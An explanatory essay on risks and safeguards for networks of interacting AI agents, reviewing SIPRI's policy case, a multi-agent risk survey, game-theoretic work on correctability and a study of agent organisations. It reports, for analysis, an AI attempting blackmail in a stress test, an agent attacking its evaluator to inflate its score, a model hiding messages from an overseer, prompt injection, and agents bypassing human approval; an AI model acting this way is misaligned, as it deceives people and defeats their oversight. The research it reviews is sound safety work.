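# Safeguards for networks of interacting AI agents, and the case for starting before the technology matures

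## What is a network of AI agents, and how mature is it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and services, with little human direction. Whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent asked to arrange a trip will search for flights, check them against the traveller's calendar, fill in the booking form and carry on until the trip is booked or something blocks it.

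A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Two agents that keep editing the same file form a multi-agent system even if neither has information about the other. "Network of agents" is a looser name for the same thing, often used when there are many agents or no single owner.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected such systems to become common because companies keep adopting agents, agents that act on their own have an edge over systems that wait for a human, and agents interact more often as people deploy more of them. Software is also cheap to copy, so a company that has paid to train a model can run millions of instances of it.

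### Why agents are hard to predict

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Ordinary software surrounds the model and gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, such as a search for flights from Oslo to Rome on 3 May. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes another request, and the loop continues, sometimes for thousands of rounds, until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

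Autonomous software is much older than AI agents. A thermostat acts without supervision, and so does a trading program that sells a share when its price drops below a set level. Both follow rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone can read the rules to see what the program will do in a given case.

In an autumn 2025 essay, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) point out that the computation inside agents built on language models is hard to observe and understand, and that the same input does not always produce the same output. The output varies because the model usually picks each word at random from likely candidates, favouring the more probable ones. Long tasks increase the variation, because one different word early on can send the agent to a different website, and everything it does afterwards depends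 on what it found there. The agent also reads web pages, emails and messages written by strangers, and the model may treat a sentence in any of them as an instruction.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents with the same model and similar instructions often make the same choice, even when they have a great many options. An observer might therefore have little idea what one agent will do and still be fairly confident that fifty copies of it will do much the same thing.

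### Three ways for agents to meet

**An orchestrator with subagents.** An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called subagents. For the trip above, it might assign flights to one subagent, hotels to another and visa rules to a third, then combine their answers into an itinerary. One person or company usually controls all the agents. Each subagent receives a written assignment and returns a result, so the orchestrator uses it much like a flight search or any other tool.

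In some networks, the agents are **peers sharing a workspace**, and none is in charge. Suppose three colleagues each ask their own agent to tidy the office's shared drive. One agent sorts the files by client, another sorts them by year, and the third deletes whatever looks like a duplicate. Nobody told the agents about each other, and they keep undoing each other's work. Anthropic has observed similar clashes between agents with contradictory instructions in real deployments.

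In some networks, agents with different owners interact on the open internet. For example, a buyer's agent looks for a second-hand bicycle and haggles with a seller's agent. The two may run on models from rival companies, under instructions the other side cannot see. Their owners want different prices, so some conflict is normal and even healthy. But the buyer's agent may have no good way to tell an honest seller from a thief who has set up an agent to collect card numbers.

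Real systems mix these arrangements. The bicycle buyer's agent might be an orchestrator with a subagent for checking prices. Who can step in matters most for safety. The owner of an orchestrator can rewrite every instruction in the system or shut it down. Colleagues with a shared drive can at least talk to each other once they notice a problem. On the open internet, there may be nobody with authority over both agents.

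### What travels between agents

Agents from different makers need a common format before they can exchange anything. Two open protocols do much of this work.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A calendar service, for example, lists the operations it offers, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The agent requests one of those operations and gets the result back. The service can also supply documents and ready-made prompts.

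Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a small file that lists its skills, web address and login method. Another agent can read the card, send a task, and receive progress updates and the finished work without access to the first agent's internal workings.

Neither protocol is still a single company's project. In June 2025, Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts.

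The protocols specify how messages are delivered and can carry proof of who is logging in. They don't determine whether the receiving agent should believe a message or obey it. Attackers can also exploit the plain-language descriptions, because these become part of the text that the model reads.

### Safeguards on a model and safeguards on an interaction

Most existing safeguards apply to a single model or agent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Some use a second model to check an agent's actions before it takes them, and some monitor the agent while it works and call in a human when it crosses a threshold. SIPRI's researchers list these as current practice.

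An interaction safeguard is a measure, such as identification or a rate limit, that governs how agents deal with each other rather than how one model is trained. Roads similarly need traffic lights to govern what happens when drivers meet, even if every driver has passed a driving test.

In the bicycle sale, refusal training may stop an honest seller's agent from helping with fraud, but it does nothing about a thief who runs a model without that training. A reliable way to check who the seller's agent is acting for would help regardless of which model the thief uses. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents flooded a shared queue with requests until hardly any work got through. Each request is harmless on its own, so checking requests one at a time would not catch the problem. A cap on requests per agent would address it directly.

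The line between safeguards on a single agent and safeguards on interactions is not always sharp. Monitoring, for example, is a single-agent safeguard when it covers one agent's actions and an interaction safeguard when it covers the traffic between several. A useful test is whether the measure would still work if one of the agents came from an unknown party.

### Strong agents, immature networks

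In 2025, SIPRI's researchers could describe agentic AI as "still in its infancy" and limited to relatively simple tasks, such as managing calendars and booking flights. That description combined three kinds of maturity: what a single agent can do, how well agents work with each other as peers, and how far institutions understand and oversee them. Since then, the first has advanced much further than the other two, and as of December 2026 single agents are strong but their networks are still immature.

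The usual measure of what **single agents** can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it should complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

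*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

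Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's score would have given about ten hours by November 2026. A working week is around four times that. The comparison is rough, since METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in between, but progress was clearly faster than a seven-month doubling.

Benchmarks somewhat overstate the models' abilities, because many of their tasks come with a clear specification and an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines real assignments from the company's researchers. In October 2026, agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring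 training runs for problems, but 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise is not a reliable measure of ability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

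These are good reasons not to read "a working week" as "can replace an employee for a week". But the 2025 description is still out of date, because even on the least favourable of these numbers, agents now do a sizeable share of half-day research jobs alone, which goes well beyond managing calendars.

**Agents as peers.** In August 2026, about a year after SIPRI's essay and with far stronger models available, Anthropic wrote that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy." Its researchers found that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result, as an orchestrator does with its subagents. It also helps when the parts of a job are independent, as in a search for software flaws, where one agent's miss does not spoil another's work.

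Agents struggle when they have to deal with each other over time as equals, with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. On a shared programming project, some of the older models made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Several newer ones avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only the most recent model in that test, Sonnet 5, both shared files and got its changes accepted. Models are improving, but Anthropic does not think this progress comes automatically from making each model smarter or better aligned.

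All of this evidence comes from Claude models working with other Claude models. Agents from different companies, with different owners, are the harder case. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that agents become harder to anticipate once they are out in the world and interacting. "It's a bit early days," he said, "but what we're seeing is a bit concerning."

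Institutional oversight has progressed the least, partly because of the speed at which agents act. Courts, regulators and company compliance departments assume that a person can review a decision while it still matters. Anthropic's researchers doubt that this will hold once agents deal mostly with other agents. People also rely on reputation and legal recourse to keep strangers honest, and the researchers see no equivalent yet for agents.

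Measurement is also difficult, even for single agents. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this wide range to a test that the best models had nearly exhausted. Testing is even less developed for groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues observed in early 2025 that developers build and test their systems in isolation, partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare and mostly confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses. Later that year, SIPRI's researchers found no framework that required AI companies to test how their agents behave with a competitor's agents, or that made such tests possible.

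## What is SIPRI's case for early safeguards?

SIPRI has studied armed conflict, weapons and arms control since 1966. AI agents are an unusual subject for it, but its researchers took them up because governments may soon use them in public services, critical infrastructure and armed forces, where a bad interaction could harm many people or set two states against each other. Their essay, *Before it's too late: Why a world of interacting AI agents demands new safeguards*, is a short policy piece with no experiments of its own. It came out shortly before SIPRI held a webinar on it, *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, on 15 October 2025.

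### The argument step by step

Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva don't number their premises, but the reasoning of the SIPRI essay runs roughly like this:

1. Interaction between agents creates risks of its own, and these remain even if each agent does what its user wants.
2. Current safety work mostly covers one model, or one company's agents, at a time.
3. The early stages of a technology offer a window for effective safety measures, and that window can close very quickly.
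4. A retrofit, meaning a safeguard that people add once a technology is already in wide use, is often costly and cumbersome.
5. Agents are still at an early stage, so governments and companies should start on safeguards for interactions now.

The claims about interaction and current safety work establish that the problem is neglected, but not that it is urgent, since people could leave it until they understood agents better. Only the claims about the window for acting and about retrofitting safeguards later support urgency. These claims take up two sentences near the end, with no historical example or cost figure, although whether to regulate a technology early or late is an old dispute.

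The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that people can design a useful safeguard before they have seen how large networks of agents fail. This seems true of some safeguards. A way to identify each agent would help after almost any accident, as number plates do on the road. It is less obviously true of rules of behaviour, because nobody yet knows which behaviour most needs a rule.

The claim that agents are at an early stage now holds better for networks of agents than for single agents. SIPRI's essay cited METR's forecast that agents might, within a decade, do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. Little more than a year after the essay, single agents could do tasks that take people about a working week. If the window for early safeguards closes when single agents become capable, much of it has already gone, but if it closes when networks become too widespread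 to change easily, it is still open. The essay refers to technology that is "broadly adopted", which suggests that SIPRI meant the spread of networks. In that case, faster progress strengthens the case for early safeguards because it leaves less time.

### Attacks and accidents

SIPRI's researchers describe four ways in which interaction could do harm. One, which they call highly likely, is that criminals or states will attack the exchanges between agents. They could use prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction. In the bicycle sale, a thief's agent might add a line to its offer telling the buyer's agent to send over the buyer's card details. Attackers could also use these exchanges to spread viruses or disinformation, or for sabotage. Each new connection gives them another way in and adds a dependency between systems, which makes the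 knock-on effects of a break-in harder to foresee.

This is the best supported of the four. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), cites a study in which every multi-agent system tested was open to attacks that exploit agents' trust in each other's messages. It also reports that attackers have used prompt injection against Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, to steal sensitive data.

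Harm can also come from miscoordination, the failure of agents with compatible goals to act together successfully. SIPRI's researchers imagine a group of agents running a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens without human help. The agents operating the equipment fail to coordinate on biosafety standards, and pathogens escape. The essay doesn't specify the mistake, but it could be as simple as one agent opening a cabinet because its own step is finished, while the agent responsible for sterilising it is still waiting for a message. In a similar scenario, agents in different government services accidentally disclose private data about citizens. Perhaps one agent passes on a confidential file and the next treats whatever it receives as cleared for release.

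Both scenarios are imagined. The one real precedent in this part of the essay is the flash crash of 2010, when high-frequency trading programs helped reduce the value of US shares by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The essay calls this a cost, though Rickli and Knappe note that the loss was temporary. The crash is also a loose precedent for the laboratory scenario, because the trading programs were competitors and nobody had asked them to cooperate.

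Rickli and Knappe cite a study of more than 200 use cases, which reported that 80% of multi-agent projects fail because of complexity and coordination problems. This suggests that miscoordination is common, but it is little evidence of how often miscoordination is dangerous, since a project that fails in testing mostly just loses money.

### Conflict and emergent behaviour

In the scenario for conflict, meaning harmful competition between agents whose goals differ, one state deploys an agent to break into networks and another deploys an agent to protect them. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get past defences more easily and give it more access. The defending agent learns that active defence, which can include striking back at the attacker's machines, works better than only blocking intrusions. Each change gives the other side a reason to go further, until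 the cyberattacks have physical consequences. Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone. SIPRI thinks human oversight and procedures for managing escalation could prevent the spiral.

This scenario is also imagined, and it assumes, without saying so, that the two agents can learn from each clash. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use, so the owners would have to retrain the agents on the results, or the agents would have to keep notes on what worked. Both are possible, but retraining would give humans a natural point to notice the escalation.

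Rickli and Knappe come closer to providing evidence. They class partly autonomous cyberattacks as already demonstrated and fully autonomous ones as plausible within one to three years. They also cite a controlled experiment in which agents built on language models escalated simulated crises, and in some runs chose to strike first and to use simulated nuclear weapons. They caution that such games are simplified. The results make it more believable that an agent would escalate, but it is still speculation that two agents would push each other into increasingly aggressive tactics on real networks.

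The last of the four concerns is emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody specified and that the members do not show alone. SIPRI's researchers compare an ant colony with a single ant. Some emergent behaviour would be welcome, such as a group of agents becoming better at spotting malicious software. But the researchers worry that agents might learn together to get around the safeguards developers placed on each of them, or start to collude, deceive and coerce. They think people may be able to contain such behaviour among a few agents, but would find it much harder across many interacting systems.

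They give three pieces of evidence, which differ a lot in how well they fit:

- In a stress test, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail company officials while pursuing harmless-looking business goals. This is worrying, but it was one agent acting against people, so it supports the case for making single agents safe and does little for the claim about groups.
- According to some reports, two AI systems spontaneously developed a language of their own that humans mostly could not follow. This at least involves interaction. If agents did it routinely, people could no longer supervise them by reading their messages.
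- In an experiment, populations of language models formed social conventions without any central coordination. This is the closest fit, since the group did something nobody had specified. But a convention is usually harmless, and agents that can settle on one may be better at avoiding miscoordination.

The idea that shared conventions could lead to collusion or coercion is speculative. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in a 2025 survey, which covers much of the same ground, that most of the dynamics they described had "not yet emerged".

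### What SIPRI's researchers propose

SIPRI's researchers want to close the gap in testing between companies with neutral sandboxes, closed environments where agents from different providers can interact without affecting real systems. They name three bodies that could help coordinate this: the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (which links government institutes), and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group of leading AI developers). They don't specify how the three would divide the work, who would pay, or whether companies would have to take part. Participation matters because a neutral sandbox is of little use if competitors stay away.

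The technical proposals are brief:

- **Control access** to the communication networks that agents use.
- **Develop protocols** for communication between agents. Agent2Agent already existed, but it does not settle which messages an agent should believe.
- **Give each agent a unique ID.** In April 2026, Rickli and Knappe still found no standard framework for verifying agents' identities.
- **Build regulatory agents** that monitor other agents.

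The authors warn that a regulatory agent might collude with the agents it monitors, or that they might attack it. Rickli and Knappe cite an experiment in which an agent noticed that its evaluator was not human and, unprompted, attacked the evaluator to manipulate its own score.

SIPRI's researchers also want a "social contract" for AI agents, meaning behavioural norms that guide and limit how agents deal with each other. They believe this could prevent many interaction problems, but admit that writing the norms is "no small task". They give no example, but one such norm might be that an agent must disclose whom it acts for before it negotiates. Somebody would still have to decide whether to train the norm into models, put it in their instructions or build it into the protocols.

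The remaining option is not to use agents. SIPRI stresses that large-scale deployment is a choice, and asks potential users in every sector to consider whether to adopt agents at all, especially in life sciences, infrastructure and defence. This is the simplest proposal and in some cases the strongest. A laboratory that keeps people in charge of its pathogens avoids the imagined accident without any sandbox or treaty. The option works less well for the cyber duel, because a state that holds back can't be sure its rival will do the same.

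SIPRI wants industry, governments and civil society to act together on these measures, and it wants the subject on the agenda of existing international AI initiatives. Its claim that fragmentary efforts "can only be ineffective" seems too strong, since whoever runs a shared queue, for example, can cap requests without anyone else's help. Coordination matters most where no single owner has authority over both interacting agents.

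### The funder

A grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation supported the essay, though the authors alone are responsible for its views. The Foundation has its own interest in the subject. It commissioned the survey by Hammond and colleagues, and two of its staff, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, made a public appeal on the same theme in *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*.

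The circle of experts is also small. The survey lists "emergent agency" and "multi-agent security" among its risk factors, and these match two of SIPRI's four concerns. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who co-wrote the survey, spoke at SIPRI's webinar alongside Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and Sarah Shoker of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Agreement between the essay and the survey should therefore not count as two independent findings, though this overlap does not make the argument wrong.

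### How two Geneva institutes approach the problem

In an April 2026 paper for the GCSP, a foundation supported by the Swiss government, Rickli and Knappe conclude that people should deal with the risks during development, before deployment at scale. This is nearly the same as SIPRI's conclusion about timing, and both papers say that safety work often focuses on individual agents.

They are more sceptical about the technology, however. They describe "agent washing", in which companies relabel simple chatbots as agents, and cite a 2025 report that only about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell agents offered real ones. In one test of a company staffed entirely by agents, the best performers completed 25% of their tasks. Agents have improved much since then, so that result is a poor guide to their abilities in late 2026, but the warning about marketing still seems fair.

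Rickli and Knappe think safeguards are urgent despite these limits, because of competition. The United States and China, and companies within each country, fear being second, so they may deploy agents before making them secure. The paper adds a self-interested reason for patience in deployment, which is missing from SIPRI's essay. A first mover may be stuck with insecure systems, while "fast followers" learn from its mistakes.

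Competition also makes SIPRI's option of not deploying look harder. Rickli and Knappe consider bans, for example on agents in autonomous weapons, but judge them unlikely because of rivalry between states, commercial incentives and the technology's mix of civilian and military uses.

The remedies differ more than the timing does. SIPRI's proposals mostly concern what happens between agents. Rickli and Knappe mostly address the organisations that deploy them:

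- Governments should set conditions when they buy agents, share information, and establish human oversight and clear rules for delegation.
- Armed forces should attack their own systems to find weaknesses, invest in simulated and physical tests, and adapt their doctrines.
- Policymakers should agree on definitions, standardise evaluations and keep track of incidents.

These steps are easier to begin because an army can test its own agents without anyone else's consent. But the army still can't test how its agents behave with an adversary's, which is the gap that worries SIPRI. Rickli and Knappe also note that restricting and monitoring agents takes away some of the autonomy that made them worth using, a drawback that SIPRI's researchers don't discuss.

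Rickli and Knappe suggest holding international discussions in forums such as the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits on military AI. They concede that the UN groups have struggled to reach agreement, and they expect shared terms and more confidence between states to come sooner than comprehensive rules. At the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain, according to SIPRI, Boulanin discussed whether agentic AI poses fundamentally new challenges for peace and security.

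The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also in Geneva, followed on 5 November 2026. Its *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026) covers what agents can do, the risks to peace and security, and ways to strengthen safeguards. UNIDIR had brought the topic to diplomats a year earlier, at an event alongside the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The invitation to that event, *From intelligence to agency* (2025), defined agentic AI by a system's ability to pursue objectives and act on its own. That definition emphasizes each system's independence, whereas SIPRI's researchers start from what happens when several systems interact.

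Between the two Geneva publications, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate UN body of 40 experts, assessed the break-in. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), supports part of SIPRI's case, namely that safeguards are falling behind capabilities and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, adds that "we are not starting from zero", because aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards.

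The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them. If they don't, governments and companies may have to pay for a retrofit even though they acted in time. A limit that the network enforces from outside, such as a cap on requests, would probably remain more effective than a norm that each agent has to choose to follow.

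## Can agents that are each safe form an unsafe group?

SIPRI's argument starts from the claim that interaction between agents creates risks even if every agent does what its user wants. The same thing often happens in groups of people. One person at a concert can see better by standing up, but once everyone stands, nobody sees better than before and everyone is less comfortable, even though no one was malicious or confused.

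In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that a group may lack the safety properties of its members and may also have dangerous abilities that none of them has. It is less clear how often this happens with AI agents, and whether it is a different problem from making each agent behave well.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

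The fullest classification of multi-agent risks is in the 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues. They cover risks that are new, much harder to address or different in kind once there are several agents. They leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, including the whole problem of aligning one agent with its user. They sort the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

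Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. For the survey, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Each model would have been a safe driver in the country whose rules it had learned, but when the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

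The survey defines conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with different goals where at least one could have done better without another doing worse. Agents can therefore be in conflict without fighting. For example, an assistant serves its user well by booking a table at every restaurant in town so that the user can decide later. But if every assistant does this, most people can't get a table and the restaurants sit half empty.

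Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In markets with two competitors, their margins rose by 28%, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, and more capable agents are better at achieving their goals.

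The survey also lists seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of these failures:

- Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another doesn't. A used-car seller knows the car's faults, and a buyer who can't trust the seller's description may walk away from a perfectly good car.
- Network effects depend on how agents are connected. When GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles over and over, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.
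- Selection pressures favour some traits over others, through training or through users' choices. Agents that competed at hide-and-seek developed sophisticated tool use.
- Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon did this until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
- Problems of commitment and trust arise when agents can't make believable promises, or can't take back the ones they make. A "dead hand", a weapon system that retaliates automatically, makes a threat believable and a false alarm much harder to stop.
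- Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals which no member has. An attacker can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking parts and get several safe models to complete it between them.
- Multi-agent security covers attacks and evasions that need more than one agent. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4 got hidden messages to another, past an equally capable overseer, 26% of the time.

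These factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. It works well as a checklist, but it doesn't show how likely each failure is. Several of its cases involve models or pricing software far simpler than the agents of late 2026.

### Ten agents and one server

Agents that each serve their own user loyally can harm all of the users. Suppose ten agents, each with a different user, share a server that handles 100 requests a minute. Overload wastes server capacity, so each request above 100 lowers the number served by 0.4. The server picks requests at random, so each agent's share of the service is about equal to its share of the requests. Each agent can send either 10 or 20 requests a minute.

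If each agent sends 10 requests, the server handles all 100 and each agent gets 10 served. Now one agent switches to sending 20. The total rises to 110, the server handles 96, and the agent that switched gets 20/110 of those 96, or about 17.5. The others drop to about 8.7 each. One user has gained about 7.5 requests, and the other nine have lost about 11.5 in total.

The same calculation works for any number of agents sending 20:

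| Other agents sending 20 | Served if this agent sends 10 | Served if this agent sends 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

An agent that sends 20 requests instead of 10 gets about three-quarters more served, whatever the others do. So all ten send 20, the server handles only 60 of the 200 requests, and each agent gets 6 served. Every user is worse off than when all the agents sent 10, even though each agent made the best choice for its own user.

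The early signs are also misleading. When five agents send 20 requests, each still gets 10.7 served, which is more than under the original arrangement. The heavy senders themselves fall below 10 only when a sixth joins them. Testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem, because a single agent that sends 20 requests to an idle server gets all 20 served.

### When agents that accept correction stop waiting for it

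A slow server is a mild harm. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) studies whether people can still stop the agents, which is a more basic kind of safety. An agent is correctable, or "corrigible" in the technical literature, if it lets people stop or change it.

They start from a model of a single agent in *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017). The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The person knows what the action is worth to them, which could be negative, but the agent doesn't. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting at once or switching off, because the person approves good actions and blocks bad ones. An agent that is unsure therefore has a reason to defer.

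Real overseers make mistakes. In the model, a person approves an action worth *u* with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more errors. Waiting now has a downside, because the person might block a good action. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agent's estimate of *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). The agent therefore defers more when it is more uncertain and less when the overseer is more error-prone. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

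In an example with two agents, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, with one agent in charge of each and one marketing manager who can stop both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so together they are worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other −0.48, again with σ and β at 1. The agents choose at the same time and can't talk to each other. Each cell in the table gives the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

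| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is correctable by itself. If the other agent has scrapped its campaign, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48, so it waits. But if agent 2 is waiting, agent 1 does better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39), because a manager with a free choice might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also prefers launching (0.10) to waiting (0.03). Both launching without asking is the only outcome in which neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited.

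The two agents work for the same firm and receive the same payoff. They disagree only about which campaign is good.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that correctability carries over to the group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, agents that are each willing to wait will also wait as a group, whatever their beliefs and however many there are. Small departures from that sum can break the result. For example, an agent whose action is worth 0.4 on average waits when alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, its action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it stops waiting. The researchers found similar failures under several other ways of combining values, and they regard failure as the norm.

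This proves that the failure is possible, but is weak evidence of how often real agents would behave this way. The campaign example has thin margins, with beliefs set just inside the limit. The problem disappears if the manager never errs, since waiting is then always at least as good as launching. Agents that could talk might agree to wait, though they might also mislead each other. Agents built on language models also don't choose by working through a payoff table.

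### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a team largely from Anthropic, tested real language models in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an "AI organisation", a group of agents on the same model with different roles and a common goal. In each task, a business aim conflicted with an ethical one.

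In ten tasks the agents acted as consultants. One client, for example, wanted to increase a regional bank's market presence and profits. The researchers based each request on a US enforcement action, in this case one against Countrywide Financial over discriminatory lending. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one agent wrote the final proposal. A language model then graded the proposal's business value and how well it followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

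The other two tasks were programming jobs with automatic scoring. One was for a news recommender, where false stories attracted more views. The other was for an intensive care treatment policy, where treating a patient for sepsis cost eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations got better business results than the single agent but behaved less ethically. On the consultancy tasks, they scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. On each programming job, they scored about 0.15 lower on ethics.

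More frequent refusals by single agents could explain only part of the consultancy gap. A refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but when Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, about 78% of the gap remained. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. These raters also scored organisations lower, giving them an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. The automatic grader's gap was larger (0.42 against 0.85), so the grader may have exaggerated the effect.

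The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent split up a job, each subagent worked on its own piece and tended to overlook concerns that weren't in its written assignment. For example, an agent assigned to produce financial projections produced only those. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics.

When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues also ignored them and then left them off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap. The researchers sampled 90 ways of arranging the organisation, with between 3 and 16 agents, and the gap didn't depend much on the arrangement.

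The ethics gap between single agents and organisations depended heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task, single agents and organisations improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps. Two OpenAI models mostly showed none, GPT-4.1 because it scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini because it had trouble sending emails in the right format.

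All five models date from 2025, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models. Shen and colleagues' evidence does support their narrower claim that, on some realistic tasks, a model that follows its developer's rules when working alone stops following them when working as part of an organisation.

### Is this single-agent alignment under another name?

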